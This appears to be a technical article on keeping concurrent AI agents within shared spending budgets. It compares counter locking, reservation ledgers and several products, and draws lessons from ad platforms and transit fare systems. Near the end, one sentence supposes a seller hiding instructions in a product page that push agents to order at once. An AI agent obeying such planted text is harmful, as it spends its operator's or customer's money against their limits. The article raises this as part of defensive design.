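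The outcome doesn't depend on unlucky timing, so it repeats in every trial. Khan also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero. The 30 trials are closer to one result repeated 30 times than to 30 independent observations, so he warns against relying on the significance test. The experiment shows that this code overspends under these conditions, but not how often agents that start at different times would collide.

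The failure also depends on the size of the budget, so a developer who tests with a generous budget would never see the bug. Khan tried budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100, and the unlocked code overspent only at 50 and 60, where the three calls together exceeded the budget.

The versions that never overspent provide evidence of varying strength. The 60-unit split allowed no calls, because each child's share of 20 was below the estimate of 31. With a budget of 100, the unlocked code would also have stayed within the limit. The locked Rust version used a shorter prompt that cost 1 unit, so three calls would have cost only 3 units. But it allowed only one call, which shows that the lock worked.

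The locked Python counter was therefore the only version that made full-price calls without overspending at a budget where the unlocked code failed. It kept to the limit as well as the specialised Rust type did, and at 60 units it completed a call while the split completed none. It could have completed a second call, since the first settled at 23 units and left 37, enough to reserve another 31, but the refused children didn't try again. The Rust type's advantage is that the compiler rejects the unlocked version.

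In Khan's test of a Rust framework, four agents spent $0.04 of a shared $0.05 budget. The pool was first come, first served, and the agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. An operator who wants to give each agent a fair share needs a separate rule.

### Step limits and checks after the call

In many frameworks, an agent can overspend even when it works alone. Khan ran a single agent in a retry loop with a $0.02 budget, 30 times under each of five existing control methods, and it overspent every time. As in the race experiment, the runs were nearly identical, so they show how the methods work rather than how often they fail.

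Three of the methods were step limits in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. These stop an endless loop but don't cap spending, because the cost of a step varies. In another test with a budget of $0.0054, step limits let an Anthropic model exceed it by up to 1,395%. An operator can turn a step limit into a money limit only by multiplying it by the maximum charge per step and by the number of agents. If each step is a single call that can cost up to $0.30, three agents with 20 steps each can spend up to $18.

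The other two methods, Khan's cost-tracking add-on and LiteLLM's gateway, did count money. They checked the total after each reply, so they allowed the call that took spending over the budget and refused the next one. With several agents, every call already in progress can add to the excess. Agent Contracts, a framework by Ye and Tan, checks before each call. With a $0.02 budget and Claude Haiku 4.5, it never overspent, and neither did a locked counter or Khan's Rust version.

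Khan's result for LiteLLM no longer describes its default behaviour. He cites documentation for version 1.78, and the release notes mention reservations by version 1.84. Other software, such as the separate library liter-llm, still checks the limit without reserving any budget. Liter-llm's documentation describes its "hard" limit as best-effort when several requests run at once. The library adds each request's cost to its total atomically, but only after the reply, so concurrent requests can all pass the check before their costs are counted.

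### Current products compared

The table's descriptions of the products come from their makers' own documentation: LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, Docker's *Budget* for its agent software, *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* from the data platform Snowflake, and a Microsoft post about TokenOps. Its description of the providers' caps comes from Khan.

| Product | What it counts | When it checks | Reserves money? | How late the total can be | Spans several keys or processes? |
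|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Dollars per key, team, user, agent session and more | Before the call | Yes, by default, with exceptions | No figure given; a restarted counter can be out of date | Yes, both |
| Docker | Dollars, tokens and working time per session | Between turns, after the charge | Not stated | One turn | Several agents in one session; separate processes not stated |
| Snowflake | Credits per month for a group of users | Periodically, after the charge | Not stated | Two or eight hours, depending on the setting | All tagged users of the shared agent |
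| TokenOps (Microsoft) | Dollars per run | Before the call | Not stated | By default, until calls in progress report their cost | Yes, if all calls carry the same run identifier |
| Caps from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS (Khan's description, not checked against the providers' documentation) | Spending per organisation, workspace or account | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked for keys and processes; one provider only |

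**LiteLLM.** The gateway follows the reserve-and-settle algorithm, with a maximum charge that it estimates from the prompt, the output cap and the model's price.

All the servers in a LiteLLM deployment share one running total in Redis, a fast data store. If Redis restarts from an old copy, the total can be too low, and agents may spend past the limit until LiteLLM corrects it. The `fail_closed_budget_enforcement` setting makes LiteLLM compare the total with a database figure that can be a few seconds old. If LiteLLM can't verify the total in either place, it refuses the request.

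The default also seems to allow a small overspend near the limit, so a strict budget needs the fail-closed setting turned on. According to LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1*, that setting now refuses a request if its worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget. Previously, such a request ran with a smaller reservation, and the change doesn't affect deployments without the setting. If $0.10 remains and a call can cost $0.30, LiteLLM may reserve only $0.10 by default, and the agent could overspend by $0.20.

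Until the release described in LiteLLM's *v1 84 0*, a request without an output cap reserved everything left in the budget, so one such request could block all others. LiteLLM's *v1.87.3* added a switch that turns reservations off. LiteLLM recommends it only as a temporary fix when old reservations keep blocking new requests, because concurrent requests can overspend while reservations are off.

In Docker, agents that list the same named budget share it. But Docker checks the budget only between turns, so a run can exceed it by the cost of the turn in progress. In Docker's example, a run stops after spending $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget. If three agents work at the same time, the excess could presumably include the cost of a turn from each.

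A budget also lasts for only one session. Three sessions that each have a $100 budget can spend $300.

**Snowflake.** An operator writes a procedure that removes a group's access, and Snowflake runs it after the group's spending reaches a threshold. The delay can be up to eight hours, or two with the low-latency option. If the threshold is 500 credits, a group that uses 20 credits an hour could overspend by 160 credits, or by 40 with the low-latency option. To keep that group within 500 credits despite an eight-hour delay, the operator would have to set the threshold at 340, which works only if the group doesn't start spending faster.

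In the first version of Microsoft's TokenOps, two agents in separate processes each had their own counter for the same $2 budget, so together they could spend $4. The system still passed all its tests. Unlike a typical race condition, this bug can occur even when the agents run one after another. In Microsoft's test, one agent did research and then passed its findings to the other, which started with a new counter.

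Microsoft replaced the separate counters with a shared ledger. TokenOps can now compare the most the next call could use with the remaining budget, then shorten the reply or stop the run if the call doesn't fit. By default, each process reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger after the call, so two processes can still act on outdated totals. The strict option reads the shared ledger before each call, which adds a network round trip.

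The ledger records calls in progress, but the post doesn't say whether it reserves their cost atomically, so even the strict option may not prevent the race. In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced average spending per run from $0.068 to $0.014, and 26 runs finished successfully within the cap, compared with 18 without any control. These figures show that TokenOps saves money when agents waste it, but they don't measure what happens when several agents compete for the last part of a budget.

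**Model providers.** Khan describes spending limits for organisations at OpenAI and workspaces at Anthropic, and AWS budgets that can cut off access when an account reaches a threshold. He considers them stronger than limits in an agent's own software because the agent's code can't bypass them, but they can't add up spending across several providers. Khan also lists OpenAI's `max_completion_tokens` among the caps on a whole session, but it limits only one reply. Before relying on a provider's cap as a strict limit, an operator should find out how far its total can lag behind actual spending and whether it counts calls in progress.

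Operators can test any of these products with a version of Khan's experiment by setting a budget that covers one maximum charge but not two, sending three requests at once and counting how many go through. If the product reserves correctly, only one will. Counting accepted requests is better than looking at the bill, because three short replies may fit within the budget even if the check is broken.

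### Paid calls that never reach the check

A ledger limits only the spending that passes through it, so provider keys need the same protection as card numbers. A gateway can keep the provider's key private and give agents keys that work only with the gateway. If the provider's key is also in an agent's settings or in a tool the agent can run, calls made with that key don't count toward the limit. TokenOps has a similar weakness because it tracks only the calls that developers route through its wrapper.

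Some calls pass through the software but still escape the budget:

- LiteLLM can't price a batch job when an agent submits it, because the request names a file of prompts instead of including them. It releases the reservation after submission and records the cost when the job finishes.
- For some image and audio services that have no token price, LiteLLM can't reserve anything and checks only the spending it has already recorded.
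- LiteLLM skips the budget check for any model whose input and output prices are set to zero. If someone enters zero for a paid model by mistake, agents can use it without limit.
- Docker doesn't count models for which it has no price. It displays a warning, but the calls add nothing to the dollar total.
- If LiteLLM runs without a database, it can't add up total spending. It logs a warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit.

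A strict system would refuse calls it can't price, or reserve a high fixed amount for them. Paid tools and purchases need the same treatment, since a gateway for model calls won't record a $60 order that an agent places with a card.

Incomplete counting of spending may cause more trouble than race conditions do. Khan assigns 22 entries to problems with seeing what agents spend, twice as many as to concurrent delegation. The raters also agreed more on this group than on any other (kappa 0.78). These counts describe only his sample of complaints.

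### Paid calls charged to the wrong budget

The ledger must also charge each call to the right budget. Suppose agents A, B and C share $100, but C's purchases are mislabeled as another project's. If A reserves $60, the ledger correctly rejects B's $60 purchase. But it checks C's $60 purchase against the other project's budget and approves it, so the three agents spend $120.

LiteLLM's budget for a group of models can miss some of the agents that use those models. According to LiteLLM's *Model Access Group Budgets*, a request counts toward the group's budget only if the agent's key names that group. An agent whose key allows all models can call the same ones without drawing on the group's budget, and can continue after the budget runs out. To apply the budget to every agent, the operator has to give each one a key that names the group.

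LiteLLM can limit spending per agent session if each call includes an identifier that links it to the session. A Microsoft post argues that gateways can't hold a budget for a whole run because they count by key and a run may use several keys, but this is less true of LiteLLM than the post suggests. TokenOps depends on the same kind of identifier, and in both systems an agent that starts a new session or run may get a new budget.

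Labels can also disappear. FutureSearch, which charges customers for AI tasks, added up each task's cost by searching LiteLLM's records for a tag with the task's number. In June 2026 it upgraded LiteLLM to fix an unrelated problem. The new version removed callers' tags unless an administrator allowed them. FutureSearch had tested the fix but hadn't noticed the change to tags. When its search found no costs, its software logged "no cost data found" and charged the customer nothing.

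Removing such tags makes sense because a caller that chooses its own tag may also be able to choose which budget is charged. It is safer to assign the budget from the agent's key, which the operator controls, and to refuse requests that don't match a budget. Changes to assignments also need care because they can be delayed. In Snowflake, a new tag on a user can take up to eight hours to reach the budgets that depend on it.

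Operators can check for missing calls by comparing the provider's bill with the total across all budgets. If the bill is higher, some calls have bypassed the check or the ledger has the wrong prices. A matching total doesn't prove that each charge went to the right budget, so operators also have to compare the charges for each key.

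## When is some overspending cheaper than preventing it?

Several of the products just described count spending late. An operator may reasonably accept this if the likely overspend is small and a strict ledger would cost more, so it needs to estimate both.

### What a late total can cost

Suppose agents check a running total that records each purchase *D* seconds late. They stop when that total reaches the limit, but it doesn't yet include what they bought in the last *D* seconds. If together they spend *v* dollars a second, they overspend by about *v* × *D* dollars.

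Fifty agents that each make a $4 purchase every 20 seconds spend $10 a second. If spending totals lag by 30 seconds, as Stripe's can, the agents overspend by about $300, or 75 purchases. If they all buy at the same moments, each can fit two purchases into the 30 seconds, and the excess rises to about $400. With an eight-hour lag, the excess would be $288,000.

The amount overspent doesn't depend on the size of the budget. As a share of the budget, it equals the delay divided by the time the budget lasts. At $10 a second, a 30-second delay leads to $300 of overspending. That is 300% of a $100 budget, which lasts 10 seconds, but only about 0.8% of a $36,000 budget, which lasts an hour.

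The agents overspend at most once per budget period, and only if the budget runs out, whereas a strict check adds a little time to every purchase.

### When a strict ledger pays for itself

Let *q* be the chance that the budget runs out in a given period, and *a* the share of the excess that is a real loss to the operator. If the agents buy supplies that the operator would have ordered the next day anyway, *a* is close to 0. If nobody needs the extra goods and the seller won't take them back, *a* is 1. A strict ledger is worth its cost *C* if

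```
q × a × v × D  >  C
```

In this example, the fifty agents share a budget of $36,000 a day, which covers 9,000 purchases. The prices below are assumptions that an operator should replace with its own.

| Cost of strict checking | Assumption | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 100 ms per purchase, with agent time at $2 an hour | $0.50 |
| Refused purchases | 10 refusals near the limit, each losing $0.25 of value | $2.50 |
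| Idle money | $250 in open reservations for an hour, at 5% interest a year | Under $0.01 |
| Running the ledger | Servers and maintenance | $20.00 |
| Total | | About $23 |

The refusals occur because each agent reserves $5 for a purchase that turns out to cost $4. Near the limit, fifty open reservations hold $50 more than the agents will spend, enough for about ten more purchases. Stranded budget is harmful because it causes these refusals, since the lost interest is negligible.

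If the possible excess is $300, the ledger saves more than it costs when *q* × *a* is above roughly 8%. If the budget runs out every day and the extra goods are useless, the ledger saves a net $277 a day. If the budget runs out one day in twenty, the expected loss from overspending is at most $15 a day, which is less than the ledger costs.

The next table keeps the fifty agents and the 30-second delay but changes what the agents buy. It assumes the budget runs out every day and all spending above it is a loss.

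| Each agent's purchases | Average excess | Excess if all buy in step | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 every 20 seconds | $3.75 | About $5 | Tolerate |
| $4 every 20 seconds | $300 | About $400 | Enforce |
| $4 every 20 minutes | $5 | About $200 | Tolerate, unless agents often buy in step |
| $60 every 20 minutes | $75 | About $3,000 | Enforce |

The ledger costs roughly the same in every row because most of its cost is fixed, so whether it saves money depends heavily on the purchase price. For agents that buy every 20 seconds, the break-even price is about $0.31.

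Tolerating some overspending can also make sense when purchases are very frequent. If the calls are short and cheap, like the 50 ms lookups mentioned earlier, the delay from checking the budget before each one may be a bigger problem than the occasional overspend.

The average purchase rate is a poor guide to how often rare, large purchases will overlap. If A, B and C each make their $60 purchase at a random moment in a 30-day month, the chance that any two fall within 30 seconds of each other is about 1 in 14,000. But if one scheduled job starts all three agents, their purchases overlap every month and can exceed the $100 budget by $80. Preventing this takes little work, because the operator can have the agents take turns or add a row for the budget to a database it already runs.

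### Advertising budgets that allow an excess

Google Ads advertisers set an average daily budget for a campaign. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns can spend up to twice that amount on any one day and up to 30.4 times that amount in a month. With a budget of $10, the limits are $20 a day and $304 a month. The advertiser pays for all spending up to those limits.

Google pays for any clicks beyond these limits. In its example, a busy day brings $23 worth of clicks before the system stops showing the ads, so Google bills $20 and covers the other $3. Google says this happens in rare circumstances, when its systems don't notice the excess right away, but it gives no figures.

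The doubled daily limit lets a campaign spend more when many people are online and less when few are. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says advertisers can't opt out. The rule can surprise an advertiser whose campaign runs on only some days, because Google still aims for the full monthly limit. A campaign with a $10 daily budget that runs on ten days could spend $200 when its owner might have expected $100.

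Confluent's *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*, a post by Pinterest engineers, explains how advertising platforms give away ads. In its hypothetical example, an advertiser has $100 to spend at $0.10 per view. The spending total runs five minutes behind, so the site shows the ad 1,100 times but can charge for only 1,000. The platform bears the loss, and other advertisers miss the chance to buy the extra 100 views.

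Updating the spending total faster solves only part of this problem, because a person may click on an ad some time after it appears. Pinterest therefore estimates what the ads already sent to people's screens will cost. For each ad, it multiplies the price by the chance that the person sees it and, if the advertiser pays per click, by the chance of a click. It stops showing a campaign's ads when actual spending plus this estimate exceeds the daily budget.

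This reserves the expected charge instead of the maximum. Suppose a click costs $2 and one ad in twenty gets a click. Strict reservations of $2 would allow only 50 ads at a time on a $100 budget, and those would bring two or three clicks. Reserving $0.10 per ad would allow 1,000 ads, which would bring about 50 clicks. If people click independently, the total would typically be about seven clicks, or $14, above or below that. The engineers report that overdelivery fell significantly, but don't say by how much.

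Averaging works because each ad is a small part of the total. An operator could likewise reserve the expected cost of thousands of model calls, but three $60 purchases are too few to average out.

At DoorDash, a delivery company, the advertiser pays for any overspending. According to *Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), DoorDash charges for an ad when a customer clicks on it and then places an order. If the customer clicks before the campaign reaches its daily goal but orders afterwards, DoorDash takes the fee from the advertiser's monthly budget, up to a maximum called the billing cap. A campaign that exceeds its goal day after day can run out of money before the month ends, and its ads then disappear for several days.

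Campaigns by big advertisers exceeded their goals by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024 and by nearly 25% in the first week of June.

Part of the cause was a feature meant to prevent underspending. DoorDash normally holds back some of a campaign's ads to spread its spending over the day, but in the last few hours it spent any remaining money as fast as possible. That raised the spending rate just as campaigns approached their goals, when *v* × *D* matters most.

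The company changed the feature to delay the final rush for campaigns with a history of overspending, and to phase the rush in over an hour. With the paper's sample settings, the rush begins 85% of the way through the day for a campaign that usually overspends by 3%, and 95% of the way through for one that usually overspends by 50%. A square-root formula sets the times in between, so a campaign that overspends by 15% already waits until about 90%.

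In a week-long test that split each campaign's budget between the old and new versions, average overspending fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Garg and colleagues caution that the small number of advertisers made statistical significance hard to reach.

DoorDash also had to fix a feedback loop. When a later start reduced a campaign's overspending, the formula moved the start earlier again. DoorDash now ignores changes to an earlier time until the next scheduled full recalculation. Operators who set a safety margin from recent overspending could run into the same problem, because a margin that works reduces the overspending used to set the next one.

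### Transit gates that open before the bank answers

Many transit systems let passengers pay by tapping a bank card at the gate. Operators expect a tap to take less than half a second, according to *Open Loop Payment in Public Transport* (Soehnchen, 2022), a report for the International Association of Public Transport. Getting the card issuer's approval could take longer and needs a working connection, which is hard to guarantee on a bus.

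The gate therefore makes two quick checks without contacting the issuer. It verifies cryptographically that the card is genuine and checks it against a deny list of cards that have failed before. According to Cybersource's *Card Present Connect*, a guide for developers of fare systems, the gate then opens, and the operator's central system checks that the account is valid and requests payment for all the journeys together at the end of the day.

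The first journey on a card that turns out to be bad is known as the first ride risk, and either the card's issuer or the transit operator can end up paying for it. Under the rules in Mastercard's *First Ride Risk*, the operator can collect a declined fare from the issuer if it is the first decline since the card last worked and the amount is within the country's threshold. Otherwise the operator has to recover the debt from the passenger.

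The deny list limits how much any one card can cost. According to Transport for London's conditions, *Contactless Cards and Devices*, the operator retries a declined payment up to three times within 30 days and refuses the card until the passenger has paid. One card can therefore run up about a day's unpaid travel. The list also has a delay, which is up to 20 minutes for American Express cards, according to Cybersource.

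Cybersource describes a tighter bound for Discover cards in the United States. The operator requests approval for $1 at the first tap, needs no approval for later taps, and can collect at most $15 before it has to request approval again.

In return, the operator gets shorter queues. *Revolutionising Transit Payments* (Kershaw, 2025) reports 1.9 million contactless bus journeys and 2.5 million rail journeys a day in London. If approval at the gate added one second to each journey, passengers would lose about 1,200 hours a day. Collecting a day's journeys in one payment also saves on transaction fees.

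It is hard to check whether the tolerance costs less than it saves. Kershaw, who runs TfL's payment operations, lists bad debts among the three main payment challenges. When asked how much it loses to fraud by accepting contactless cards, TfL refused to answer under a rule for requests that would cost too much to fulfil. The UK's information regulator upheld the refusal in *Transport for London* (ICO, 2024).

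Neither industry is a close model for agents that buy goods. An extra ad view or train journey costs the company that provides it far less than the listed price, so it can afford to give some away, but an operator whose agents order an extra $60 of supplies owes the shop the full $60.

### Strict checks only near the limit

An operator can combine the two approaches. While the recorded total is well below the limit, agents can buy first and report afterwards, because there is still room for purchases that haven't been recorded yet. Once the recorded total comes within a margin *M* of the limit, each agent has to reserve money in the ledger before it buys.

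Just before the switch, the recorded total may be a cent short of the threshold. The agents may also have spent up to *v* × *D* that it doesn't include, and one more purchase, at most the largest single charge *m*, may go through as the switch happens. The margin has to cover all of this:

```
M = v × D + m
```

Here *v* has to be the highest rate the agents can reach over any period of length *D*, since an average would be too low about half the time. The delay *D* has to include the time it takes for every agent to learn of the switch.

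Suppose the fifty agents normally spend $10 a second, and a rate limiter (software that delays or refuses purchases above a set pace) keeps them below $20 a second. Totals are up to 30 seconds late, the switch takes up to 5 seconds to reach every agent, and no purchase costs more than $10:

```
M = 20 × 35 + 10 = $710
```

With a budget of $36,000, the threshold is $35,290:

1. Below $35,290, agents buy without reserving and report each charge.
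2. When the recorded total reaches $35,290, the software tells all agents to reserve first. An agent that can't confirm which rule applies should also reserve.
3. The ledger waits 35 seconds for the late reports before it grants any reservations.
4. It then grants reservations from the money that is actually left.

The wait in step 3 is easy to forget, but skipping it could let the agents exceed the limit by $350. At the normal rate, they spend another $350 that is missing from the total at the moment of the switch. A ledger that started immediately would make $710 available when only $360 is left.

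After the wait, the remaining $360 pays for about 90 purchases of $4 each, so the ledger handles about 1% of the day's 9,000 purchases. If the budget is $100, the margin is larger than that, so the agents have to reserve from the start.

The ledger for these agents still costs $20 a day to run, and skipping 99% of the checks saves only about $0.50 of their time. The design makes more sense for fifty agents that each make a $0.001 lookup every 50 ms. Together they make 1,000 purchases a second, far more than an ordinary ledger row can handle if each commit takes 17 ms, but spend only $1 a second. If they never spend faster than that, a margin of about $35 is enough.

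The margin can be smaller if the agents slow down before they reach the threshold, because *v* is then lower when the switch happens. Samya, the system that Maiyya and colleagues built, doesn't need an estimate of the spending rate to stay within the limit, because its sites spend only from their own shares.

### Where the calculation fails

An agent can agree to pay much more than it is charged today. If each $4 purchase is the first month of a one-year contract, 75 extra purchases commit the operator to $3,600 instead of $300. The operator has to calculate the rate *v* from commitments rather than today's charges, and should use strict reservations for anything it can't cancel.

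The comparison assumes that a small excess causes a small loss, which may not hold for legal and credit limits. If going $1 over a loan agreement or a restricted grant triggers a $5,000 penalty, that first dollar causes nearly all the loss. The operator could set the agents' limit below the legal one by the margin *M*, but this protects the operator only if *v*, *D* and *m* are true maximums.

Agents that run the same model and watch the same prices may all react to the same sale. Fifty agents that each usually make a $60 purchase every 20 minutes have an average excess of $75. If a discount prompts them all to buy within the same 30 seconds, they can overspend by $3,000. Past averages won't reflect this risk if no such sale has happened yet.

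Someone can also make requests coincide on purpose. A seller might hide instructions in a product page that tell agents to order immediately, or an attacker who knows about the delay might send a burst of requests just before the total updates. The expected loss then can't be estimated from the chance of an accident, because the attacker chooses the timing. A rate limiter still bounds the loss if it covers all the agents together. Separate limits for each card or agent don't bound the total, since a fraudster with 100 bad cards can take a first ride on each.

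The inequality adds up costs as if one person paid them all, but the loss may fall on someone else. Google pays for the excess when its totals are late, so it has a reason to produce them faster. DoorDash's advertisers lose ads at the end of the month because of a delay they can't control. If an operator's agents spend a customer's money, tolerating the excess may save the operator $23 a day and cost the customer $300. The operator should then enforce the limit strictly, cover the excess itself, or get the customer's agreement to a stated maximum.
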